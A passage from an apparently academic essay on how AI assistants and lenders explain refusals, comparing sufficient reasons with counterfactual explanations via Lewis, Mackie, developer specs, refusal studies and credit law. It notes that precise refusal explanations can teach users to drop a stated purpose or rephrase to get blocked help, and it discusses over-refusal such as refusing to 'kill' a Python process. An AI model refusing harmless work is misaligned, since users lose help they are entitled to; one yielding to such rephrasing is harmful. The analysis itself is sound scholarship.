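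Explanations by sufficient reasons are also difficult to give when a model's output is partly random, because no set of facts may strictly guarantee a refusal. The usual fix is to look for facts sufficient for a certain chance of refusal. Lewis thought that allowing for undetermined effects was perhaps the most striking advantage of the counterfactual approach.

Lipton has a more practical complaint. In his example, God gives the owner of a car that is belching black smoke a complete list of conditions sufficient for the smoke. The engine needs many of those conditions to run at all, so removing one might stop the car as well as the smoke. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking *rather than running normally*. The sufficient reason for the phone refusal has the same defect, because it includes "you asked for working steps". A user who drops that part will get an answer that doesn't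 get them into the phone.

### Sufficient but irrelevant

Wesley Salmon's *Statistical Explanation* (1971) argues against the idea that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. In one example, John Jones regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. Every man who does so avoids pregnancy, so it follows that Jones will not become pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the pills made no difference. In another example, which Salmon owes to Henry Kyburg, a sample of table salt is said to dissolve in water because someone has cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves.

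Requiring a minimal sufficient reason deals with the spell. Salt dissolves anyway, so the spell drops out of "salt under a spell", and a spell alone isn't sufficient, since sand under a spell would not dissolve. The pills are harder to remove. If the pills always work, a simplified rule for avoiding pregnancy is

$$\text{no pregnancy} \iff \text{male} \lor \text{takes the pill}.$$

For Jones, "takes the pill" and "male" are each minimal sufficient reasons, because under this rule either fact alone guarantees the outcome for everybody. The rule doesn't distinguish between them, and we need to know how the pill works to see that it had nothing to act on in Jones's body. *Mackie Remixed* (Strevens, 2007) keeps Mackie's structure but assumes that the world already contains physical causal connections. We can then rule out the pills because no such connection links them to the outcome.

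A text-only assistant asked to draw a famous cartoon character might reply that it doesn't draw copyrighted characters. That rule may be true and have no exceptions, but the assistant can't draw anything, so it refuses again when the user asks for an original dragon instead.

A counterfactual explanation would have worked better. "If the character had been original, I would have drawn it" is false, and the user could find that out by asking for an original character once. The true counterfactual requires both an image tool and an original character, so the user would learn from it that the missing tool is the real obstacle.

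### Pre-emption

Suppose a filter blocks a request before the model reads it and sends the user a standard refusal, but the model would have refused the request anyway. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because the filter acts first and prevents the backup cause, the model's own refusal, from operating. Removing the filter would still leave the user with a refusal, but it would be wrong to conclude that the filter played no part, since it caused the refusal the user received.

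Mackie discusses a case from Michael Scriven with the same structure. A man's condition at four o'clock guarantees that he will have a stroke at 4.55 and die at five. At 4.50 he has an unrelated heart attack, and he dies at five. If the heart attack prevented the stroke, it is the cause of death. Mackie explains that the heart attack removed part of what was needed for death by stroke, so only one sufficient condition was present in full. Similarly, the filter stopped the request before it reached the model, so the model could not refuse it.

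Lewis's 1973 solution is to trace the steps in between. The filter's flag triggers a stop signal, which triggers the message to the user. If the signal had failed, no refusal would have appeared, because the flag would still have kept the request from the model. So the message depended on the signal, and the signal depended on the flag. Lewis counts the first event in such a chain as a cause of the last, even if the last would have happened without the first. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), he began by granting that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails. *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), a doctoral dissertation, argues against the consensus that pre-emption has refuted that analysis.

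One way to save the simple version is to treat the model's refusal and the filter's as different events, much as Lewis distinguishes the death Socrates actually died from the others he might have died. The filter's refusal would then not have occurred without the filter. This is correct, but the user wants to know whether they would have received any refusal at all.

Sufficient reasons can mislead here too. "You asked for working malware, and the model refuses all such requests" gives facts that guaranteed a refusal, but the filter blocked the request before the model could refuse it. Lewis lists pre-empted causes among the non-causes that can appear in a jointly sufficient set. Both definitions cover only which decision the system gives in each case, and leave out how it reaches that decision. Systems with and without the filter would both refuse this request, so an explanation that mentions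 only facts about the request cannot distinguish them.

A good explanation of this refusal must say both that a filter stopped the request before the model read it and that the model would have refused it too. The user learns where to complain from the filter's role, and learns from the model's likely refusal that a successful complaint about the filter won't be enough. An assistant that explains the filter's decision may guess the grounds correctly, but Lewis counts it as a defect in an explanation when the explainer is right without good reason to believe it.

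If the filter and the model both reject the request at the same moment, the refusal is overdetermined and neither pre-empts the other. Mackie compares such cases to two bullets from a firing squad that pass through a man's heart together, and says that ordinary usage doesn't settle whether either bullet caused the death. Lewis set such cases aside because he had no firm opinion about them. An explainer can avoid the puzzle by naming both the filter and the model.

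### Absolute refusals

Developers want some refusals to be absolute, so that nothing users say about themselves or their purposes changes the outcome. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models. Anthropic generally prefers judgment to rules, but lists some things Claude should never do. It considers firm rules most appropriate where mistakes would have severe consequences, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where lacking a firm commitment would reward manipulation.

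Even an absolute refusal has a counterfactual explanation, since the user could have asked for something the assistant would help with. Such explanations mislead when they concern the user's purpose. Suppose an assistant says "if there were a legitimate reason to release this virus, I would help", but no such reason is possible. Under Lewis's rule for counterfactuals, a statement with an impossible condition is automatically true, so the assistant's statement is true, but so is "if there were a legitimate reason, I would still refuse". A user who hears only the first statement would reasonably conclude that a good enough reason exists and start looking for it.

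A sufficient reason is clearly better here, because "I refuse every request for this, whoever asks and for whatever purpose" is short and spares an honest user a useless argument. The assistant can add a counterfactual about the request itself by saying, for example, that it would explain how vaccines against the virus work.

The statement "nothing you say will change this" describes the rule that the developer intends. Askell and colleagues admit that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals. Some odd wording might get through, and the statement would then be wrong about the model even though it describes the policy correctly.

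### Choosing among true counterfactuals

Suppose an assistant for contracts refuses a job only when the user has a free account and the document is also longer than 50 pages. A user with a free account submits an 80-page contract. The assistant replies, "If you had a paid account, I would have reviewed it." That explanation is true and minimal, but the assistant would also have reviewed the contract if the user had submitted it in two halves. The company that wrote the reply has an interest in which explanation the user hears.

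People often make selections like this. Lewis observes that when we call something "the" cause, we may be picking out what is abnormal, what someone can control, what we consider good or bad, or simply what we want to talk about. His own analysis doesn't rank causes, but it shows why listeners may infer too much from a selected counterfactual. When several possible situations are equally close to the actual one, Lewis counts a counterfactual as true only if it holds in all of them. By this test, "If you had paid, I would have helped" is true, but "If I had helped, it would have been because you paid" is false, because the user might have split the document instead. A listener who hears the first statement can easily come to believe the second.

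Explanations that cite something missing leave even more choice about what to cite. A user refused dosage information may lack a medical licence, a hospital account and a letter from a doctor. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, by Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, addresses the general problem that the world seems to be full of things that did not happen and of their consequences.

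Two methods make the selection less arbitrary. Watson and colleagues let each user rank the possible explanations by their own preferences, though an assistant seldom knows what those are. Lipton's foils let the user choose by asking a narrower question. "Why did you refuse my contract but review my colleague's?" rules out the account type if the colleague also has a free account. In this example, a sufficient reason makes the choice unnecessary, because "You have a free account and the document is over 50 pages" shows the user that they could either upgrade the account or shorten the document. But when a refusal has several sufficient reasons, an explainer can still steer the listener by choosing which one to give.

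Some counterfactuals concern things that a person cannot change. In Asher and colleagues' example, a woman who was refused a loan would have got it if she had been a man. This is useless to her as advice, but it is the most important fact the bank could disclose, because it is evidence of discrimination. An explainer who tries to be helpful by leaving out every unchangeable fact would leave this one out too.

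The choice of comparison can hide the same fact. Mackie points out that we look for causes within a "causal field", the range of cases among which the cause has to make a difference. Radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer when he hadn't before, but not why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not, because everyone in that field was exposed. Similarly, a bank that compares a refused woman only with other women will never find that her sex mattered, however many counterfactuals it tests.

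A counterfactual about a fact the listener can't change misleads mainly when they take it as a suggestion. Saying "this affected the decision, and you can't do anything about it" removes the confusion. A retired applicant whose income is fixed needs a similar warning about income, even though people can generally change theirs.

### What would change its mind

A user who is refused help unlocking someone else's phone may ask the assistant, "What would change your mind?" This could mean three things. The user may want to know which other requests the assistant would accept, such as a general question about how phone locks work. They may want to know what evidence about themselves would help, such as proof of the owner's permission. Or they may want to know what argument would show that the rule about other people's phones is wrong.

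In the earlier notation, where a model assigns the decision $f(x)$ to a case $x$, a different request or new evidence changes $x$. Someone who argues that the rule is wrong wants to replace $f$ with another function. A counterfactual explanation keeps $f$ fixed, so it can cover requests and evidence but not a change of rule. Evidence also differs from a change in the underlying facts. A brother who has had permission all along needs a way to prove it, not a change in anything about the phone or its owner.

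In a chat, arguments and evidence both arrive as text. If an eloquent speech about property rights persuades the assistant to give the steps, the model's real decision function already included an exception for such speeches, and the speech did not revise the rule. A thief could use the same exception.

The main objection to an assistant saying "a good enough argument would change my answer" is that it invites everyone to try, and the arguments that work will be the persuasive ones, which aren't always sound. Askell and colleagues want Claude to keep to its absolute limits even if somebody has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. But an assistant that won't consider any argument looks dogmatic, and sometimes it will be wrong. Askell and colleagues also write that rules can fail in unforeseen situations, and that Anthropic tries to explain the rules it does impose because it wants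 Claude to understand and ideally agree with them.

These positions conflict less once we distinguish who can act on the argument. Askell and colleagues call their document "a perpetual work in progress" and expect parts of it to look mistaken later. The developer can therefore be open to reasons while the assistant holds firm within a conversation. An assistant that says "I won't make an exception here, but you can tell the company why you think the rule is wrong" shows openness without rewarding persistence. This works only if someone at the company reads the complaints. For a low-stakes rule, such as one that stops a bank's assistant from discussing recipes, letting users persuade the assistant itself does little harm.

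Many objections to false refusals correct a misreading of the request and don't challenge any rule. The programmer who wanted to "kill" a Python process, for example, only has to explain what "kill" meant. The assistant can accept the correction at once because no rule has to change.

### Cause and justification

The cause of a refusal is what produced it, and its justification is what makes it the right decision. A refusal can have a cause but no justification, or a justification that differs from its cause. The word "kill" can cause an assistant to refuse the programmer, although nothing justifies that refusal. The same sensitivity to words could cause it to refuse a real request for help with a murder. That refusal is right because of the danger to the victim, not because of the words in the request.

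Sufficient reasons are especially easy to mistake for justifications because they have the form of a rule. An older theory, the covering-law account, held that an explanation is a valid argument from general laws and particular facts. As the philosopher Nickel notes, this account used the same pattern to explain why an event occurred and why an action is right, whereas causal accounts deal only with events. "Whenever all of that is true, I refuse" fits the pattern well but gives no reason to think that refusing is right. To give one, the assistant would have to mention something like the harm that phone thieves do.

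The argument for sufficient reasons conflates justification with causation, because its premise about like cases concerns what would justify a decision, while Mackie's premise concerns what causes one. The same facts do both only if the rule is defensible and the system actually follows it. An assistant that quotes its developer's published policy may give an excellent justification for a refusal that came from an oversensitive classifier. Lewis describes a man who thinks a good explanation of any event has to reveal what the CIA did. Lewis argues that if the CIA had nothing to do with the event, telling the man what he hopes to hear has no merit at all. The same applies to telling a user that a principle lay behind a refusal when none did, even if the user would like to hear it.

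Whether a person needs to know the cause of a refusal or its justification depends on what they want to dispute. If a loan applicant's record wrongly lists payments as missed, the applicant needs to know that those payments caused the refusal so that they can correct the record. Another applicant may accept that they missed the payments and that this caused the refusal, but argue that payments missed during a hospital stay are weak evidence of whether someone will repay a loan. That applicant is disputing the justification, and a list of the facts that produced the decision won't show them how the lender would defend it.

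## What refused users are told and what helps them

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions on how their assistants should refuse requests. Neither company asks for sufficient reasons or counterfactual explanations by name, but some instructions favour one over the other, and a few make it hard to give an accurate explanation of either kind.

### What developers ask for

In the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to prefer a "safe completion", in which the assistant briefly explains why it can't answer in full, then gives as much of the answer as the rules allow. If a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, the assistant should decline and offer to explain how to appeal the insurer's decision or find a patient advocate. OpenAI marks a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a mistake in this case. It prefers a plain refusal when,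 for example, the user has stated an illicit purpose, and it doesn't want any refusal to be preachy.

In many of the document's sample refusals, the assistant names a kind of content it won't produce, such as instructions for making explosives, and then names something else it would do. The first part is a rough sufficient reason, because it implies that the assistant refuses every request of that kind. The second is a counterfactual explanation about the request, because it implies that the assistant would have helped if the user had asked for the alternative. This explanation is rarely minimal. The person with the insurance claim is told about a request that is clearly permitted, but not how small a change would have been enough. Leaving that out is probably an advantage when the original request was dangerous.

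The rough sufficient reason can be wrong, as two of OpenAI's own examples show. In the first, a user wants help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume so they can buy enough explosive. OpenAI wants the assistant to reply that it can't help with calculating quantities for explosives. In the second, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb without mentioning any plan to build one. OpenAI wants the assistant to do this calculation and marks the same refusal as a mistake. The reply in the first example therefore doesn't give a sufficient reason, because it leaves out the user's declared plan. OpenAI's ground for refusing is that helping would implicitly endorse that plan.

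The matching counterfactual would be "if you hadn't told me you were building it, I would have given you the volume". That is accurate, but a bomb-maker would learn from it to leave out the purpose next time. This does little harm here, since any school textbook has the formula for the volume of a sphere. The same pattern appears elsewhere in the document: the assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, yet tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. If it explained the shoplifting refusal precisely, the user would learn how to ask for the same information and get it. OpenAI acknowledges that people may misuse the answer meant for shopkeepers, and leaves such misuse to its usage policies, under which it can act against a user's account.

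OpenAI also tells its models never to ask about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. When the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the assistant should usually assume the best and help. A model that follows this instruction can't reply "tell me why you need it and I may reconsider", or give any other counterfactual explanation that depends on the user's stated purpose. Such a condition would work poorly anyway, because users could meet it by lying. OpenAI makes this point with an example about political persuasion. When a father of two asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate, it should offer general arguments but none tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get tailored arguments by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

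One sample reply gives, in a single sentence, both the reason for a refusal and what would change it. A shop has instructed its assistant not to grant refunds, and the assistant explains that it isn't authorised to give them and that an associate in the store must approve them. The approval requirement is safe to disclose because nobody can meet it just by typing.

The shop in that example had allowed its assistant to share the rule. When instructions are confidential, the assistant should avoid confirming or denying that they exist, and should acknowledge a conflict only in broad terms if honesty requires it. OpenAI notes that some of its detailed policies on dangerous information contain dangerous information themselves, so the assistant sometimes can't give a full sufficient reason. OpenAI's requirements for giving reasons are strictest when local law makes it omit information. The assistant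 must then state in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content.

These instructions date from 2025 and were replaced in October 2026 by an edition organised around five values. OpenAI dropped most of its style rules in the new edition, Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). The general passage on refusals was one of those rules, so its wording isn't a safe guide to what OpenAI asks for now. One of the five values is facilitating human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A rule could serve that aim by helping people understand, and a counterfactual by helping them act.

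At least one relevant commitment has survived, as Mowshowitz found the Spec's "red-line" principles unchanged. In the 2025 edition, these include a promise that users of OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, will have transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behaviour. OpenAI intends to keep that promise mainly by publishing the Spec. A refused user can therefore look for the rule there, but the Spec can't show them which rule the model applied or whether it applied the rule correctly. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

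In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues write that Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons for declining, but must be open about declining. It may not give a deliberately weakened answer while implying that this is the best it can do. Even when an operator's instructions keep the reason secret, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. Askell and colleagues add that Claude can often help with part of a task or suggest a safer route to the same goal.

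This favours neither form of explanation, but it ensures that users know they were refused, and without knowing that they can't ask for either one. Anthropic failed users in this respect by hiding its limits on Fable 5.

Askell and colleagues also suggest that Claude imagine everyone who might send a given message and choose the best response across all of them. If the request is dangerous enough, Claude should decline even when almost every sender is harmless. An honest explanation of such a refusal is about the message, not the user's character. Claude could say, "I refuse this whoever sends it, because a few people would misuse the answer." A scientist may find this sufficient reason less insulting than a lecture about harmful research, since it doesn't imply that they would misuse the answer.

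### What models say

Li and colleagues found that 70% of the refusals they studied gave a reason based on ethics and 23% gave no reason. They sorted the stated reasons by where the model placed responsibility: on the request when it appealed to ethics, on the developer's rules when it cited policy, and on its own limits when it claimed a lack of capacity.

Users may well respond differently to these reasons. Those told that the request is wrong may drop it or reword it to sound innocent. Those told about a company's rules can complain to the company or try a competitor, and those told that the model lacks a tool can look for a model that has it. Li and colleagues suggest that the stated reason may affect whether people change their behaviour, distrust the model or rephrase the request, but they did not test this.

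A reason based on ethics is usually not sufficient in the strict sense. "That would be harmful" guarantees a refusal only if the model refuses every harmful request. Every prompt in the set was harmful, yet these models delivered some or all of the requested material in 21% of cases. The share ranged from 8% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B to 38% for Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, and it also depended on the type of harm. Involving violent crime was close to sufficient for a refusal, since the models withheld the requested material in 95% of those cases, but they withheld it in only 47% of cases involving specialised advice, such as medical or financial advice.

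The ethical reasons a model gives for refusing may also have little to do with what drives its decision. Li and colleagues mention work by Pattison and colleagues (2026) on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule whether it is just, unjust or absurd. Suppose such a model explains that breaking the rule would be unfair to others. If the rule is changed to an absurd one, breaking it is no longer unfair, but the model still refuses, so its explanation fails a simple counterfactual test.

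Li and colleagues have no category for refusals that state a condition under which the model would have helped. They would classify a refusal containing "if you had verified permission" as ethics-based, policy-based or bare, depending on the rest of the message, so their figures don't show how often refusals include such a condition. The closest thing they recorded is whether the model gave an alternative. It offered to do something else in 55% of refusals and supplied other information or guidance in 39%. A single refusal can do both, so the two figures can't be added.

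An offer to help with some other request is a kind of counterfactual explanation, because the user learns that the model would answer that request. But the 55% includes general statements that the model is available for other tasks, from which a refused user learns almost nothing about the decision. Supplying the alternative is better evidence than offering it, because the user can see that the model answers that request. The alternative may still not be useful to them. Li and colleagues recorded only whether the refusal contained substantive help of some other kind, and did not assess its quality.

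The share of bare refusals averages 23% but varies widely between models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, Llama-3.1-8B in 77% and Llama-3.1-70B in 68%, and all three are older than most of the other models in the study. If every model counts equally, these three account for about 15 of the 23 percentage points, and the other 13 models gave no reason in only about a tenth of their refusals. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a reason based on ethics 92% of the time. Missing reasons are therefore becoming less of a problem, and the quality of the reasons matters more.

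Refusals have also become blunter. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Across all 16 models, 90% of refusals were explicit and none hedged. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI's newer models pass judgment on requests more often than GPT-4o did. This may conflict with OpenAI's instruction that refusals should never be preachy, although calling a request harmful isn't always preaching.

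A judgmental refusal is hardest to defend when the user is in distress. About 40% of refusals to requests about suicide and self-harm presented the request or the user's intention as wrong, but clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. The exact reason for the refusal matters less to a person in distress than where to find help.

Expressions of concern can also imply a judgment about the user. When a user requested instructions for paralysing someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged them to see a mental-health professional if they had thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues interpret such replies as treating the user as mentally ill. These replies also obscure the reason for the refusal, because they suggest that the user's state of mind contributed to it when the request alone was probably enough.

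Another model, GPT-5.5, assigned the labels behind these shares. Across 77 refusals, it agreed with human coders 94% of the time on the stated reason but only 83% of the time on whether the refusing model had supplied an alternative, so the 39% figure for alternatives is less certain than the 70% figure for reasons. A larger limitation is that all the prompts were harmful, so the refusals were mostly justified. Models may explain themselves differently when they refuse a harmless request, such as a programmer asking how to kill a Python process.

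### How people rate refusals

Li and colleagues studied only the models' responses, but they cite two experiments that asked users about refusals. *"As an AI Language Model, I Cannot"* (Wester et al., 2024) compared a brief denial that gave no reason with three other styles: factual, opinionated and "diverting", which steered the user towards something else. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

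In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of queries and responses, varying the user's motive and the assistant's response strategy. Ratings depended largely on the strategy and were almost the same whether the user's purpose was innocent or harmful. Participants rated partial compliance best, where the assistant gives general information but leaves out the details needed to act on it. This reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

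Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models rarely chose partial compliance on their own. Six reward models, which score answers during training, undervalued it. Developers who train with such scores may therefore be discouraging the response that people like most.

Both experiments measured how people felt about a refusal, and people can rate a refusal well for several reasons. A user who asks how to unlock a phone may prefer a general account of phone locks to a reason alone because it gives them some information, even if they don't understand the refusal any better. The account may not help them in practice either. A man whose sister has forgotten her code could enjoy reading it and still be unable to unlock her phone.

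So these results support giving people something, and they count against refusals with no reason at all. They don't show which reason to give.

### Rules against counterfactuals

Researchers have compared the two forms more directly, but with simple decision systems instead of chat assistants. The results depend on whether they measured satisfaction, understanding or success at a task.

In an early comparison, *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 participants examples of a system's decisions with automatically generated explanations, then tested how well they understood the system. Explanations of why the system behaved as it did led to better understanding and stronger trust. Explanations of why it had *not* behaved in some other way led to lower understanding, though participants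 still performed adequately. This supports giving sufficient reasons, at least for a system whose rules are simple enough to state.

In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne showed 127 volunteers the decisions of a simple AI system that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, then asked them to predict its decisions. Some volunteers received counterfactual explanations, some received causal explanations, which named a factor that had led to the decision, and others received descriptions that explained nothing. Those given counterfactual explanations predicted the decisions more accurately than those given the uninformative descriptions, but no more accurately than those given causal explanations. Yet people were more satisfied with the counterfactual explanations and trusted them more.

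Celar and Byrne (2023) found a similar split across four experiments with 731 participants in *How People Reason with Counterfactual and Causal Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Decisions*. Some of the AI's decisions concerned alcohol and driving, and others concerned chemical safety, a less familiar subject. Participants judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but again the counterfactuals did not improve their predictions of the AI's decisions any more.

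In a second experiment in the same series, however, participants had to make their own decisions instead of predicting the AI's, and counterfactual explanations improved their accuracy more than causal ones did. Celar and Byrne think this is because people who hear a counterfactual keep in mind both what happened and what might have happened instead. A refused user is arguably closer to this second group, since they have to decide what to do next.

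The causal explanations in these experiments only roughly match sufficient reasons. "The bank turned you down because you asked for a large amount" names one factor and omits the rest, such as the applicant's income. In the phone example, the equivalent would be "I refused because you had no verified permission". This conveys nearly the same fact as "if you had had verified permission, I would have helped", so it isn't surprising that people predict equally well from either. The full rule also includes the working steps and the other person's phone, so people might predict better from it, as Lim and colleagues' results suggest. But it is longer, and people might like it less.

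Warren and colleagues also found that people understand explanations about categories more readily than explanations about quantities. Many conditions for an assistant's help are categories, such as whether permission is verified or whose phone it is, while conditions for a loan are often quantities, such as income or debt. A result about one kind of decision may therefore not hold for the other, even if the explanations have the same form.

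A satisfying explanation can do harm when the decision it explains is wrong. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa and colleagues tested two styles of contrastive explanation, one based on rules and the other on examples, in a system that advised people on managing diabetes. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but neither style improved their performance compared with no explanation, and both seemed to persuade them to follow the advice even when it was incorrect. A satisfying explanation of a false refusal could likewise convince a person with a legitimate request that they shouldn't have asked.

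No experiment appears to have compared sufficient reasons with counterfactual explanations for an assistant's refusals. The results for simple systems may not apply to assistants, because those systems decide on a few listed features and their users have no reason to argue with them. A refused user wants something, can reword the request at once, and may care more about getting an alternative than about either explanation.

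An experiment could settle much of this by giving people a legitimate task, a request that the assistant refuses, and at least one permitted request that would let them finish. Participants would see the same refusal with a rule, a counterfactual, both or neither, with any offered alternative kept the same across groups. Researchers would measure satisfaction by having participants rate the reply, understanding by asking them which altered requests the assistant would answer, and success by counting how many finished the task.

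## Explaining decisions about loans, jobs and benefits

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and European companies that automate decisions about people have a related duty. Lawyers and computer scientists have argued for years about whether a refused applicant should get a "sufficient reason" or a "counterfactual explanation", though neither body of law uses these terms.

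### The American notice

In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act so that a lender who refuses credit must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Congress wanted to deter discrimination and let applicants see what had counted against them. The letter the lender sends is called an adverse action notice.

Regulation B, which fills in the details, requires the lender to give specific reasons, which must be the principal ones. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary, it may not leave out any principal reason, though giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. It need not explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short".

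A principal reason of this kind is neither a sufficient reason nor a counterfactual explanation. Another applicant with the same length of residence might have got the loan because of a higher income, so length of residence alone doesn't guarantee a refusal. The applicant also doesn't learn how many more years would have been enough, or whether any number would.

When a lender uses a scoring system, the commentary lets it choose how to identify the principal reasons. It may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 5 for time in their job. People who narrowly passed average 25 and 15 on these factors, and all applicants average 20 and 18. The first method puts income first (15 points short, against 10 for time in the job), while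 the second puts time in the job first (13 points short, against 10 for income). If a model has dozens of factors, two lenders using it could send the same person different lists of reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces these rules, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender breaks the law if its algorithm is too complex for it to give specific and accurate reasons. In a later circular, it warned lenders not to choose the closest reason on the regulation's sample form when the real reason was something else.

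The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with one about algorithmic scores in hiring (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counts 67 documents withdrawn that day and advises lawyers on how to keep using them in court. The withdrawal did not repeal the Act or Regulation B, and the official commentary is not on the CFPB's list of withdrawn guidance. Lenders with complex models therefore still owe applicants specific reasons, but applicants can no longer cite a current CFPB circular saying that complexity is no excuse.

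### A loan with two cutoffs

Suppose a lender approves an application only if income is at least 35,000 and debts are below 10,000:

$$\text{approve} \iff (\text{income} \geq 35{,}000) \wedge (\text{debts} < 10{,}000).$$

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has an income of 28,000 and debts of 12,000, and either the income or the debts would have been enough for a refusal. The refusal is overdetermined. "Your income is too low" is true, and it is a minimal sufficient reason. But if the applicant finds a job that pays 40,000 and applies again with the same debts, the lender will refuse again because of the debts.

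The lender could word its notice in several ways.

| Kind of notice | Wording |
|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | "We declined your application because your income is below 35,000. We decline every application with an income below that amount." |
| Every sufficient reason | "We declined your application for two reasons, each of which was enough by itself. Your income is below 35,000, and your debts are not below 10,000." |
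| Counterfactual | "We would have approved your application if your income had been at least 35,000 and your debts had been below 10,000." |
| Principal reasons | "The principal reasons for our decision were your income and your existing debts." |

The notice with one sufficient reason is the most misleading of these, although it is true. It would probably also break the American rules, since the debts were a principal reason too. The counterfactual notice gives the applicant the same information here as the notice with every sufficient reason, because there is only one minimal way to reverse the decision.

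The list of principal reasons doesn't show whether the applicant must fix both problems or only one. A more lenient lender might refuse only people who fail both tests. It could send this applicant the same list, but they could then get the loan by fixing either problem. With the stricter lender, they have to fix both. A correct counterfactual would tell the applicant which of these is the case.

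The most helpful wording also depends on what the applicant already believed. Asher and colleagues argue that people ask for an explanation when a decision contradicts their expectations, and that an adequate answer corrects the mistaken belief behind those expectations. An applicant who knew about the debt limit and planned to clear the debts needs to hear about income, while one who thought 12,000 was a modest debt needs to hear about the limit. A lender rarely knows what an applicant believed, which is a reason to mention both income and the debt limit.

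### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under Article 15, people subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the regulation does not define.

In their 2017 paper *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell urged companies to offer counterfactual explanations, though they doubted that the GDPR gave people a binding right to have an individual decision explained. They thought an explanation should help a person understand the decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result in future. A counterfactual could do all this without anyone having to understand how the model works internally,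 and it would reveal little of what companies regard as trade secrets.

The case for counterfactuals is strongest when applicants want to know what to change. A counterfactual can also alert an applicant to an error in the record, but it is much less helpful to someone who thinks the cutoff itself is unfair. Wachter and colleagues conceded that counterfactuals don't provide the statistical evidence needed to judge whether a system is biased, and that they may not be enough when people need to know the rationale for a decision.

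In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, settled part of the legal question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. Yet the information it gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

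The Court held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. A court-appointed expert in Vienna had wanted the company to disclose its mathematical formula, among other things. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

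One passage of the ruling comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. The Court of Justice of the European Union wrote that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. In its press release, the Court likewise wrote that such information "could in particular be appropriate". So the Court permits this kind of explanation without requiring it, and leaves the national court to judge whether it is enough.

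A single closest counterfactual might not be enough, because the Court required that the woman be able to understand which data the company used, and it wrote of the *extent* to which variations matter. The expert listed her date of birth, address and sex among the data that fed into the score. A counterfactual about her address, even if true, would leave out her date of birth and sex.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

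The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person or organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain AI systems, so it can apply when an official makes the final choice. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the text, which requires the organisation using the system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

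The right in Article 86 covers "high-risk" systems from a list that includes many uses in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits. It is also a fallback, and an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. The phrase "main elements" sounds more like reasons than like a counterfactual, but Article 86 gives companies no detailed instructions, according to a manual written for Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025).

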